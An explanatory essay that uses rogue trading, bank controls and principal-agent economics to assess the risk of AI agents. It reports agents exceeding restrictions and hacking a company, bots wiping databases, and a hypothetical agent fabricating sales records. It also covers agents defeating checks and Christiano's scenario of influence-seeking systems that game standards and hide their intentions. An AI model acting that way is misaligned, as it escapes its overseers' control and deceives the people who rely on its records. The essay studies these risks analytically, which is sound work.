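# Rogue traders and other failures of delegated agents as evidence about AI risk

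## Delegated trading and the comparison with AI agents

A rogue trader is an employee who is authorized to trade for a bank or other firm but secretly makes trades beyond that authority. Losses from rogue trading have run to billions of dollars, and in 1995 they bankrupted Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks. Economists treat such cases as an extreme form of a common problem, which is that anyone who delegates a task gives up some knowledge of how it gets done.

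The same problem arises with AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as email, databases and payment systems, with limited human approval of each step. In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Brangham and Norris reported for the American broadcaster PBS that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had violated restrictions and hacked into another company without anyone telling them to. Banks have decades of experience with people who control money and work partly unobserved. Judging whether that experience applies to AI requires knowing how the older failures happened, and therefore how a bank monitors a trade.

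### A bank and its trader

In economics, the party that delegates is called the principal, and the person or system that acts on its behalf is called the agent. A bank that gives a trader the right to buy and sell in its name is bound by his trades. It has little choice but to delegate, because prices move by the second and a manager who approved every purchase would be doing the trading himself.

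A trader's interests differ from the bank's. He collects a bonus if he makes a large profit, and although he may lose his job if he makes a large loss, the bank pays for the loss. A gamble that is bad for the bank can therefore be good for the trader, especially if he already has a loss that would end his career. Bank supervisors have long known this. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a 1998 manual for bank examiners, requires examiners to find out whether a bank pays its traders by volume and profit and, if so, what stops them from taking excessive risks to earn the money.

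The bank also knows less than the trader about how the profits were made. A good year may come from skill, luck, or a risk that has not gone wrong yet, and the bank cannot tell which from the profit figure alone. Economists call conduct "hidden action" when the principal cannot observe it directly and must infer it from results or checks. They use formal models of agency to study what pay and monitoring can do about it.

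A trader's bank is a chain of principals. Shareholders delegate to directors, directors to executives, executives to the head of a trading desk, and the desk head to the trader. A desk head may tolerate trades that the board forbids, so people at different levels of the bank may disagree about whether a trade was unauthorized.

### The life of a trade

Suppose a trader agrees to buy 10 million euros from another bank at $1.10 per euro, for delivery in three months. *Management of Operational Risk in Foreign Exchange* (2013) describes what should happen next. Its sixty recommended practices come from the Foreign Exchange Committee, an industry group sponsored by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

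The trader works in the front office, the part of the bank that trades. He or an assistant enters the deal's date, counterparty (the other side of the deal), amount and price into a computer system. This step, called trade capture, updates his position and running profit and loss, and sends the data to the systems that track credit and keep the ledger. At this stage, nearly everything the bank knows about the trade comes from that one entry.

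The trade then passes to other staff. The middle office supports and checks the traders, while the back office confirms, settles and records their trades. The Foreign Exchange Committee calls both "operations". To confirm a trade, which is the first step, each bank sends the other a statement of the terms, and staff who are independent of the traders match the statement they receive against their own records. A mismatch may be a typing error, but it may also mean that the counterparty does not recognize the trade, as would happen if the trade had never taken place. Under the committee's guidance, operations should never give up control of unconfirmed trades to the traders.

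While the deal is open, the bank revalues it every day at market prices. If the euro falls to $1.08, the purchase at $1.10 has lost $200,000, and under a typical collateral agreement the bank pays roughly that amount the next day, as variation margin. The parties may also agree on initial margin, an extra cushion in case one of them defaults and prices move before the other can close the trade. On a futures exchange, where traders buy and sell standard contracts for a later date, a central clearing house collects margin from everyone. Margin makes losses harder to hide, because even if a trader enters false trades in the bank's books, someone still has to send cash to cover the losses on real ones.

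The trade settles after three months. The bank pays $11 million and receives 10 million euros through accounts that it holds at other banks in each currency. Staff then reconcile the accounts by comparing the cash movements they expected with those that occurred. Any incoming payment that is missing, unexpected or in the wrong amount needs an explanation. The Foreign Exchange Committee wants reconciliation done no later than the day after settlement and describes it as a main line of defense in detecting fraud. Separate daily checks compare the traders' positions and profits with those in the operations system, and someone outside the trading desk verifies the prices behind both.

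These safeguards are all meant to keep any one person from controlling every step of a trade. Examiners following the Federal Reserve's manual must check that people who initiate trades do not also confirm them, revalue them, enter them in the ledger or resolve disputes about them. Even within the back office, different people should confirm and reconcile trades. The manual's questionnaire also asks whether every employee takes two consecutive weeks of vacation a year. A deception that needs daily upkeep is likely to surface while the person responsible is away.

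A fictitious trade has no counterparty to confirm it and brings in no cash on settlement day. Anyone who enters one has to get past the confirmation and settlement checks, and keep doing so for as long as they need the lie.

### Limits and value at risk

A position limit caps how large a holding a trader, a desk or a whole bank may have. The Federal Reserve's manual says that the bank's board should approve the limits and that control staff outside the trading function should monitor them. The limits need not be absolute, but a trader who wants to exceed one should first get at least oral approval from senior managers outside the trading area, and the bank should keep a written record. A holding above the limit is therefore not misconduct in itself, because a senior manager may have approved it.

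Size alone is a crude guide to risk, since $100 million of three-month government bills can lose far less in a day than $100 million of shares. Value at risk (VaR) puts different holdings on one scale by estimating the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. If a portfolio's one-day VaR is $10 million at the 95 percent level, its owner should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how much more, so the loss on that day could be $11 million or $500 million. Examiners therefore have reason to ask, as the manual also has them do, whether management has considered the largest losses that adverse events might bring, including unlikely events.

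Limits and VaR both rely on the positions in the bank's records, so fictitious trades can make both unreliable. Banks commonly manage the net position, which is what remains after offsetting trades cancel out. If a trader buys $1 billion of shares and records a fictitious sale of the same amount, the recorded net position is close to zero. The trader appears to be within the limit and VaR is small, but the bank is exposed to the full $1 billion.

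### Three kinds of failure

A rogue trader, in the strict sense, makes unauthorized trades and conceals them. Nick Leeson, who traded futures for Barings in Singapore, hid losses of about £800 million that bankrupted the bank in 1995. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale in Paris, built up unauthorized positions in stock-index futures that cost the bank €4.9 billion in January 2008.

Sanctioned delegation is risk-taking that the agent's superiors approved or knew of, even if they misjudged its size. In the best-known example, a JPMorgan Chase trader nicknamed the "London Whale" lost the bank about $6 billion in 2012 on very large credit positions that his superiors knew about.

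Trading software can malfunction and cause large losses without any trader's involvement. On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent the stock market a large number of orders that nobody at the firm intended, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

People can disagree about which category a case belongs in. Kerviel has maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and ignored it while it made money, which the bank denies. If he were right, part of his case would belong under sanctioned delegation.

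Sorting these failures by type matters for AI because a different safeguard failed in each. When a trader falsifies records, every limit and risk figure computed from them is wrong. JPMorgan had the positions on its books but mismeasured their risk, so better reconciliation would not have fixed the problem. At Knight nobody was hiding anything, but the loss was complete before noon, so a control designed to catch errors by the next morning would have been of little use. An AI agent might falsify a record, carry out a plan whose risk its user misjudged when approving it, or repeat a mistaken action thousands of times. A single figure for "agent failures" would combine all three, making it hard to tell which control is needed.

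### Reasoning from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new kind of event. The method is short. Count the past events, divide by the exposure that produced them, multiply by the new exposure, and then adjust for the ways in which the new situation differs:

expected events = (past events ÷ past exposure) × new exposure × adjustment

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 20 large cases of rogue trading in 2 million trader-years, or one per 100,000 trader-years, where a trader-year is one trader working for one year. A company that runs 5,000 AI agents for a year and counts each as one trader would expect 0.05 cases, or about a one-in-twenty chance of a case. If it has reason to think agents are three times as prone to such conduct, it would expect 0.15 cases.

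This approach makes forecasts less dependent on guesswork. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who forecast from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic, and the record of similar projects helps correct this. But every case belongs to many classes. Leeson was a bank employee, a trader, a futures trader and a manager of a distant branch, and each of those groups has its own rate. The choice of unit of exposure also matters a great deal, since an AI agent may take more actions in an hour than a trader takes in a month. Most of the disagreement about AI will be over the adjustment, which has to be based on something other than the count.

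One could also start from a much broader class of cases. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an article from the British defense and security institute RUSI, compares AI with insiders of every sort, whose offenses range from fraud and theft to sabotage and espionage, and argues that an AI insider could in principle commit any of them. This class supplies many more cases, but it mixes people who stole secrets for a foreign state with people who were trying to win back a trading loss, so a rate calculated from it may describe neither group.

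### McCallum's "Rogue Operator Threat"

Q McCallum recently argued for the narrower comparison in a blog post that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished. He calls the danger the Rogue Operator Threat, or ROT, and chose "operator" over "agentic" because he thinks it applies to any automated system.

The traders McCallum describes have much in common with AI agents. Both act on behalf of a business that lets them work independently, and both can have wide reach and too little oversight. Both can also do damage that builds up over a long period until an accident or outside event exposes it. By McCallum's account, Leeson had logged fraudulent trades for three years when the Kobe earthquake moved markets against him and exposed the damage. McCallum imagines an AI agent that keeps creating records of nonexistent sales orders until a budget review or an investor's due diligence leads someone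 to check whether the orders are real.

He expects AI agents to put more firms and more capital at risk than rogue traders do, along with anyone doing business with those firms. Rogue traders work in investment banks, whereas companies in many industries will deploy agents and, in their hurry, give them more leeway than the work requires.

The argument from breadth gives much stronger support for the claim that AI agents will cause more problems than for the claim that they will put more capital at risk. A larger exposure produces more events even if the rate per agent is no higher than it was for traders, but each event won't necessarily be as large. A trader can lose billions because his bank lets him take positions far bigger than the cash he puts down, while an agent that orders office supplies has no such leverage.

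McCallum's account of motive is weaker. His trader loses money, hides the loss, trades to win it back, loses again and repeats. This fits Leeson fairly well, but Kerviel ended 2007 with a large hidden gain. The fear of discovery that drives the cycle also has no obvious counterpart in the system that invents sales orders, which might be making an unnoticed error. McCallum worries about errors that grow undetected, whatever their cause, so this hardly affects his argument. But the cause matters a great deal when estimating the risk, because ordinary checks will find a careless mistake sooner or later, while an agent that works to defeat them can avoid detection for years. McCallum's real examples, bots that deleted emails and wiped a production database, were discovered at once and look more like Knight Capital than Barings.

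The evidence on rogue traders also has a selection problem. McCallum observes that they hope to carry on until they can replace the fake records with real money, and that this never happens. That is true in the scandals, but a trader who won the money back and corrected the books would not have caused a scandal, so nobody would have counted him.

He proposes remedies used on trading floors: narrow authority, monitoring and separation of duties. A company might require human approval once a bot places more than ten orders an hour. It might also periodically erase the bot's memory or swap in a new bot, which is the equivalent of sending a trader on vacation. The vacation rule works because the replacement is a different person with no stake in the deception. A new bot running on the same model may be much less independent.

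McCallum does not quantify any of this, and testing the analogy requires three measures. The first is frequency, the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The second is time to detection. In cases of deliberate hiding, this is the concealment period, the time from the first hidden unauthorized act to its discovery by the principal. The third is the total loss by the time someone stops the activity. Time to detection and the size of the loss are only loosely related. Leeson took about three years to lose £800 million, while Knight's software lost more than $400 million before most of the firm's staff could have understood what was going wrong.

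## What agency theory predicts about hidden action

Since the 1970s, economists have studied hidden action with models that relate an agent's behavior to his pay, his alternatives and the chance that someone checks on him. The economist Robin Hanson sees nothing in these models to support the fear of an AI catastrophe.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines the costs of delegating as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the value still lost because the agent does not do exactly what the principal would want. At a bank, the salaries of the reconciliation staff are a monitoring cost, while a rogue trader's losses are part of the value still lost. A sensible principal stops adding checks once another dollar of checking would save less than a dollar, so some misconduct is to be expected even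 at a well-run bank.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) is a standard treatment of hidden action. In his model, the principal sees a result that depends partly on the agent's conduct and partly on luck, and can base the agent's pay only on what she sees. Holmström showed that any free additional signal about the agent's conduct, even a noisy one, can improve the contract.

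### A worked example

Suppose an agent can do a job carefully or carelessly. The job succeeds with probability 0.8 if he takes care and 0.5 if he does not, and care costs him 3 in effort. The principal sees only whether the job succeeded, so she pays him w for success and nothing for failure. He has no better offer elsewhere and no savings that she could seize. He will take care only if it leaves him at least as well off as carelessness:

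0.8w − 3 ≥ 0.5w, so 0.3w ≥ 3 and w ≥ 10

The principal has to offer 10 for success, and since a careful agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, she pays 8 on average. If she could watch him work, she could pay him 3 for taking care and nothing otherwise, and he would accept. Because she can't observe his conduct perfectly, he gets 5 more than the least he would accept. This excess is called the agency rent.

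The principal may decide that care is not worth paying for. If success is worth 20 to her, care adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 in value and costs the agent only 3 in effort, so both could gain from it. But careful work leaves her with 16 − 8 = 8 after she pays the agent, while careless work leaves her with 10 because she need pay nothing for it. She therefore chooses careless work, and the possible gain is lost even though nobody has broken a rule.

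Competition among agents cannot eliminate the rent in this example. An agent who offers to do the job for 6 gains only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 by taking care, which is less than the 3 it costs him, so the principal knows that he would be careless. A penalty for failure would eliminate the rent. If the agent received 5 for success and forfeited 5 for failure, he would be willing to take care and would earn just enough to cover his effort. Holmström's agent can bear such penalties but dislikes risk, so the principal has to compensate him for an uncertain income. This compensation costs her money but leaves him no better off than he would be elsewhere.

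### What a check is worth

The principal can pay less for care if she adds a check that catches carelessness half the time and cancels the pay when it does. A careless agent then collects only if he succeeds and escapes the check, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The agent will take care if 0.8w − 3 ≥ 0.25w, so w falls to about 5.5, average pay to 4.4 and the rent to 1.4. A principal who was already paying for care saves about 3.6 per job. A principal who values success at 20 had settled for careless work, which left her with 10. With the check, she does better to pay for care, which leaves her with 16 − 4.4 = 11.6 before the cost of the check, so she should buy it if it costs less than about 1.6. Researchers have run field tests of whether real workers respond to monitoring in this way.

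The calculation assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the check. Suppose he can defeat it, for instance by altering a record, at a cost to himself of 1. At a wage of 5.5, he now gets about 1.7 from being careless and hiding it, compared with 1.4 from taking care, so he is careless and hides it. To get careful work again, the principal would have to raise the wage to about 6.7, and the rent would rise to 2.3. If she does not know that the check can be defeated, she will keep paying 5.5 for careless work that passes every inspection.

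### Gambling with nothing left to lose

Suppose a trader has hidden a loss of $10 million and will lose his job when the auditors find it. He can make a bet that wins $10 million with probability 0.3 and loses $20 million with probability 0.7. The bet loses $11 million on average, so no bank would approve it. But it gives him a 30 percent chance of keeping his job, and being fired over $30 million is no worse for him than being fired over $10 million. He therefore has a reason to make the bet, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

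The incentive is just as strong after he loses. Suppose he is $10 million behind, can find bets at even odds, and each time stakes the full amount he is behind, so winning clears the loss and losing doubles it. If he is willing to make up to five such bets, he has a 31-in-32 chance of recovering and a 1-in-32 chance of ending up $320 million down. His average loss is still $10 million. If real traders behaved this way, nearly all would recover before being caught, and the known scandals would be a small and unrepresentative share of the concealed losses.

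The argument holds only if the punishment is about the same for any loss. A trader who expects a longer prison sentence for a bigger loss has a reason to stop. The bank can also encourage honesty. If reporting the $10 million loss gave the trader a 40 percent chance of keeping his job, he would do better to report it than to take the 30 percent gamble. A policy of firing everyone who admits a loss removes that chance. The argument does not show what motivates real traders, and it would apply to an AI agent only if the agent acted to avoid being shut down or replaced.

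### Measured and unmeasured work

Most jobs involve several tasks, and the principal can usually measure some better than others. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the consequences in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an employee divides ten hours between making sales, which his firm can count, and keeping accurate records, which it cannot easily assess. The firm needs both, and his day is worth the hours he spends on sales multiplied by the hours he spends on records. On a flat salary he has no reason to favor either task, so he spends five hours on each, as the firm asks, and the day is worth 25. If the firm adds a commission on sales, he spends all ten hours selling and none on records, so the day is worth nothing.

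Holmström and Milgrom found that a flat salary can be better than a bonus even if the firm measures sales perfectly. They also found a case for putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. Banks do something similar when they pay traders for profits and have other people keep the records, although they do it mainly to prevent fraud.

### Hanson's challenge to Christiano

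In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that begins with the same difference between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing measurable goals, and the measures gradually stop tracking what people care about. For example, companies come to profit by manipulating consumers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. In the second part of the scenario, training produces systems that seek influence and game whatever standard people apply to them. Once society depends on these systems, many of them may fail at the same time, and people may be unable to regain control.

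Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated this as a claim about agency and compared it with what economists know about agents. He thought it plausible that losses from imperfect delegation grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that people who get twice as much done through agents lose about twice as much to them and still come out ahead. On Hanson's reading, Christiano's claim required losses to grow so much faster than gains that people ended up far worse off.

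Economists have found many things that make agency harder, including hidden information, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can coordinate with one another. Hanson pointed out that they have not found that smarter agents make it harder, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in that sense infinitely smart, and the agents' rents are still modest. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the estate, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable managers.

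Some child rulers have fared badly. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III. But advisers and generals have overthrown adult rulers too, so a list of deposed children proves little. We would need to compare how often children and adults were overthrown, and how often this happened to children with more and less able regents.

Christiano's reply appears in a later article, Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked him whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, and he said it did not. In his view, AI systems collect ordinary rents and so become collectively richer and more influential. People may become richer too, just as Americans can gain in absolute terms from China's rise. The danger he sees is a later conflict with AI systems that have grown powerful.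 Even without a conflict, he said, people would lose something because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". He made a similar correction in the comments on his original post, writing that the trouble was not really AI systems becoming worse at their intended goals.

This answers Hanson's objection about the size of the rents, but it also means the evidence can't be used to assess the risk of catastrophe. Agency models can help estimate how much an agent earns from a job, but they don't cover whether it later uses those earnings to fight its employer. Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading was reasonable given the wording of Christiano's post.

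The size of the rents still matters, because Hanson and Christiano agree that rents are what would make AI systems rich. Carlier and Davidson expected rents to be higher for complex, opaque tasks. They also expected competition to lower rents, since an AI is far easier to copy than a skilled worker. They first wrote that agents "will" get rents, but changed this to "could" after a commenter, Wei Dai, asked why competition would not eliminate them. The worked example gives one possible answer, but it depends on the agent having nothing to forfeit. An AI that stops running when its task ends may also be unable to save what it gains.

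### What the models leave out

Carlier and Davidson also considered the older fear that a single, very capable system will pursue a badly specified goal with disastrous results. They found that agency models provide little evidence for or against it, mainly because of three assumptions common in these models.

In most models the principal knows every action available to the agent, though not which one he takes. The disaster feared from AI is one the principal never thought of. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI that controls the climate. He replied that if the principal rewards the AI for reducing carbon dioxide, but overlooks a chemical reaction that would do this and indirectly kill everyone, "she could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". He thought economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly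 from the assumption.

Suppose the agent in the worked example can also fake a success, which costs him 1 and will eventually cost the principal 100. At a wage of 10 he gets 9 by faking and 5 by taking care, so he fakes. A higher wage makes faking even more attractive relative to taking care, because a fake always earns the wage and careful work earns it only 80 percent of the time. The principal loses 110, including the wage, while the agent gains 9, so the agent's rent is a poor guide to the damage.

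This also weakens Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents. The original agent was perfectly rational, but he had only two options, and more intelligence would not have given him a third. His principal knew the odds and could decline to hire him, so delegation could never leave her worse off on average. Losses in such a model are modest partly because of these assumptions.

Another common assumption is that the principal is at least as capable as the agent. Carlier and Davidson said they searched extensively but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could build such models but mostly had not, because they did not need them for the questions they were studying. A reader objected that Carlier and Davidson had not explained how they searched, which matters because their finding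 depends on how thorough the search was.

Finally, most models assume that someone will enforce the contract. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had objected to Hanson that institutions might be unable to restrain advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson gave this objection less weight because they thought contracts would be enforceable while AI systems were about as capable as people, and that people would stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. A commenter replied that people might carry on if the losses were small compared with the benefits, or if the systems hid their intentions until it was too late. Kerviel's case supports the point about hiding, since a bank cannot stop using an agent over misconduct it has not discovered.

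### Hanson's answer

Carlier and Davidson had attributed to Hanson the view that agency research was strong evidence against very high rents. He replied in the comments that he had claimed only that the burden of argument falls on anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the agents economists have studied. He dismissed the complaint that the models are limited and sensitive to their assumptions, since the same could be said of any theory. He also argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so if models that omit this unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to add it. He added that a conclusion can be useful even if it follows quickly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

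Hanson is right that sensitivity to assumptions is not enough to discredit a model, but it limits what one can infer from a general impression that rents are modest. In the worked example, the rent is 5 without a check, 1.4 with one, and 2.3 with a check the agent can easily evade, though the job and the perfectly rational agent are the same each time. To predict the rent in a new case, one would need to know which of these conditions applies.

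His point about unawareness is harder to dismiss. Banks have long known that a trader might falsify records, so they confirm trades with the other side, even though they may not foresee a particular trick. Anyone who expects AI to be much worse has to explain why its principals would overlook whole categories of action. Carlier and Davidson's explanation was a sudden and very large difference in intelligence. They accepted that such a break with past experience counts against the scenario, and agency models can't settle whether it will happen.

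The objection about capability still holds in a narrower form. Two papers are too few to show that smarter agents are either safe or dangerous. Hanson's "all else equal" also excludes much of what people worry about. A more capable agent may discover more actions that its principal cannot see, and Hanson himself lists hidden action among the things that make agency harder. He also lists coordination among agents, and copies of one AI system may coordinate more easily than human employees do. But the copies are also easy to replace, which reduces the difficulty.

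### Recent work on AI delegation

Carlier and Davidson knew of no economic research on rents collected by AI agents. The work that followed in 2025 and 2026 has come partly from lawyers and computer scientists, and much of it is about which of the usual remedies would work on an AI.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025; published in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in 2026) described a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission or whether it may delegate to other agents. Kolt argued that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it acts at great speed and scale. He called for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable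 for harm the agents cause.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, questioned whether agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave enough like the agent in the theory. Their behavior can vary when the same instruction is repeated or when it is reworded without changing its meaning. A principal who wants to change an AI agent's incentives has to understand what motivates it or assume that it responds as a person would. This concern is more basic than Hanson's question about intelligence, because a wage of 10 secures careful work only if the agent wants the 10 and consistently acts on that.

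Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, were more optimistic about applying the theory. They considered systems where one AI agent divides a task among others and combines their answers. The supervising agent does not see everything a subordinate has read and may not see the subordinate's reasoning, so hidden action arises between machines much as it does between people. Rauba and colleagues recommended mechanism design, the branch of economics about choosing rules and rewards so that self-interested agents produce the outcome the designer wants. In their illustration, a mine owner who cannot observe effort pays a bonus when the miner finds gold. The bonus works because the miner wants money. Gabison and Xian question whether anyone knows the equivalent for an AI agent.

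Carlier and Davidson suggested computing power as a substitute for wages, since an AI needs it to run. But an AI agent may have no stable desire for more of it. Then the principal can only limit what the agent can do and check what it has done. In the worked example, the check deters carelessness, so there is none to catch. If an AI agent is indifferent to the penalty, the same check can only catch bad work after the agent has done it, and it misses half of that work.

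## What studies of monitored workers found

Economists have tested whether checks deter misconduct by studying callers, waiters, students and financial advisers. Few of these people could have bankrupted an employer as Leeson did, but there are enough of them to study statistically.

### False pledges at a call center

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes a field experiment at a company whose employees telephoned people to ask for donations. A caller could report a pledge that nobody had made. The company varied how often it caught these false claims, and the researchers looked at whether callers made more of them when they were less likely to be caught.

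The study tested the "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the callers behaved this way, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring. Whether callers responded depended partly on how well they thought the company treated them.

Some callers in the unresponsive group may have been dishonest. A caller who never invents pledges and one who invents them whatever the risk of detection would both show no response. The experiment is good evidence that detection deters some people, but it doesn't show that a company can safely leave the others unchecked.

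The experiment's main strength is that the company changed the checks deliberately. In ordinary business records, a firm may check most where it already suspects cheating, which can make checks look useless. The experiment's main limitation is that it covers only one company and one minor kind of fraud.

### Theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) used a much larger sample, 392 restaurants from five American chains between 2010 and 2012, but was not a true experiment. Every restaurant adopted software that searched its sales records for signs of theft and sent the manager a weekly report naming the servers involved. In the most common fraud, known as the wagon wheel, a server takes payment for a drink, then moves it to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The records then show one drink sold instead of two, and the server keeps the extra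 payment.

The restaurants received the software at different times, depending mainly on when the vendor's installation team could reach them. The researchers could therefore compare the change at restaurants that had just adopted it with the change at restaurants still waiting. The vendor also ran the software on older records, so the researchers could see suspected thefts from before the managers received any reports.

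Theft flagged by the software fell by about 22 percent, or $24 a week at the average restaurant. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although some restaurants had no data for the third month. Theft per hour fell by five or six cents both across a restaurant's whole staff and among the same individuals followed over time, so most of the improvement came from existing servers changing their behavior.

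Managers seem to have fired few servers. Most of the managers interviewed were reluctant to, because new servers are expensive to train and they would have had to replace much of their staff. Instead, they mostly told the servers about the software. Servers with earlier flagged thefts became more likely to leave, but not especially in the two weeks after a new flag, which suggests that they quit rather than being fired.

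Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 percent, more than a hundred times the fall in flagged theft. Pierce and colleagues think servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, and the average tip did rise slightly. But the software flags only blatant cases, so some of the new revenue may be money that servers had previously stolen without triggering a flag. Managers may also have had more time to improve the service. The restaurants began receiving weekly rankings of their servers at the same time, which might also have raised sales. But bartenders, whom the vendor did not rank, improved by similar amounts.

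These uncertainties make the 22 percent figure hard to generalize. Total theft fell by less than that if servers switched to methods the software could not recognize, such as taking food from the storeroom, and by far more if much of the extra revenue was cash that servers had previously been stealing.

### When control backfires

Monitoring may also annoy people who would have behaved well without it. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested a related idea with a laboratory game. The principal either sets a minimum or leaves the agent free, and the agent then decides how much to do for the principal at his own expense. A selfish agent would do nothing if left free, so the principal should always gain by setting a minimum. But most agents did less when the principal set one, and most of those who did less said they took it as a sign of distrust.

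Whether control benefits the principal depends on how strict it is. Suppose six agents in ten would give 30 if trusted and the other four would give nothing, for an average of 18, but any minimum makes all ten give exactly the minimum. The principal then gets 13 less per agent with a minimum of 5 than with trust, and 7 more with a minimum of 25. These numbers are invented, but Kosfeld and Falk also found that control did not consistently help or hurt the principal.

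Researchers who later repeated the game with several groups of students largely confirmed the hidden cost, but it was usually too small to significantly undermine economic incentives. In another variant, the effect disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. The game also measures generosity, which matters less in a bank's back office, because a bank that reconciles its accounts every morning doesn't rely on its traders' generosity to keep them accurate.

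*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment closer to ordinary work. Researchers hired students to identify euro coins and varied whether they monitored the work and how harshly they penalized mistakes. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, and it made the students substantially less punctual regardless of the penalties. Ten percent of the students stole, and monitoring did not affect the theft rate.

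This conflicts with the restaurant results less than it seems to. The restaurants used software to detect theft, and theft fell. The students' employers monitored mistakes, so a student who stole a coin was no more likely to get caught than before. Waiters who resented being monitored also stood to lose tips if they gave worse service, while students may have lost nothing by arriving late. Monitoring can backfire, but the evidence for this is strongest where people can easily withhold effort that nobody measures or pays for.

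### How far a minority is responsible

If a few dishonest people commit most misconduct, an employer can solve much of the problem by removing them. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied this in the career records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, using a public database of customer disputes and disciplinary events. The database covered 1.2 million advisers, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. The study did not experimentally vary the checks on advisers.

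Egan and colleagues found that 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and about a third of those had offended more than once. Prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If they made up 7 percent of advisers at a given time, they would have accounted for about 5 × 7 = 35 percent of new cases. An employer who refused to hire anyone with a record would avoid a disproportionate share of misconduct, but most cases would still come from advisers with clean records.

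About half of financial advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those who did found another job in financial services within a year. So out of 100 offenders, about 50 kept their jobs and another 22 returned to the industry within a year.

Misconduct was also concentrated in particular firms. At some of the largest, more than 15 percent of advisers had misconduct records, while at other firms none did. These figures alone do not show whether lax firms attract dishonest advisers or make honest ones worse. The database also omits advisers who were never caught, and if firms watch prior offenders more closely, part of the apparent difference between them and other advisers comes from better detection.

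In the restaurants, theft was more widely spread. The software flagged no theft in 87 percent of the weeks that individual servers worked, but 4,034 servers had at least one flagged theft before their managers began receiving reports. That is 18 percent of all servers and bartenders in the data, including those hired later. In 2013, Pierce and colleagues concluded that misconduct was "primarily" the result of how managers run a business. In the version published in 2015, they claimed only that it was "not solely" a matter of individual ethics, which is easier to defend. Their results show that managers can change behavior, but many servers may have stolen nothing under either system.

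### Why small misconduct does not give the rate of ruin

Seven percent would be far too high an estimate of the share of traders who will become rogue traders, since it would mean 70 at a bank with 1,000 traders. The obvious difference between traders and the workers in these studies is opportunity, since a waiter can steal only from the money he handles. Egan and colleagues reported median damages of $40,000 in cases of adviser misconduct, and Kerviel's loss was more than 100,000 times as large.

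One might try to correct for this by estimating what share of cases become enormous. The median is no help, because it gives no information about how quickly large losses become rarer as their size increases. Suppose that for any loss x above the median, the chance that a case exceeds it is

P(loss > x) = 0.5 × (40,000 ÷ x)^a

where a higher value of a means that large losses are rarer. If a is 1, about one case in 50,000 exceeds $1 billion. If a is 2, the figure is about one in 1.25 billion. Both versions have the same median and would look similar in a small sample, but in 100,000 cases one would expect two billion-dollar losses under the first and almost certainly none under the second. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers need data on large losses, which are scarce.

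Even the restaurant data show a hint of this problem. Flagged theft averaged $108 a week, but one restaurant lost $3,273 in one week and $5,470 in the next. An estimate of the worst week based on a typical one would have been far too low, though even a $5,470 loss would not ruin a restaurant chain.

The restaurant data are also a small sample, covering about 439,000 server-weeks, or 8,400 years of work. At the invented rate used earlier, one disaster per 100,000 trader-years, we would expect 0.08 disasters in that time, so the absence of any is weak evidence that they are rare. As a rule of thumb, if nothing happens in n years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is one in 2,800 years. The adviser data cover far more work, roughly 8 million adviser-years according to an extract on the blog The Irrelevant Investor. But most advisers manage clients' savings and have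 no authority to risk their firm's capital, so even a complete count of their offenses would leave out the kind of loss that destroyed Barings.

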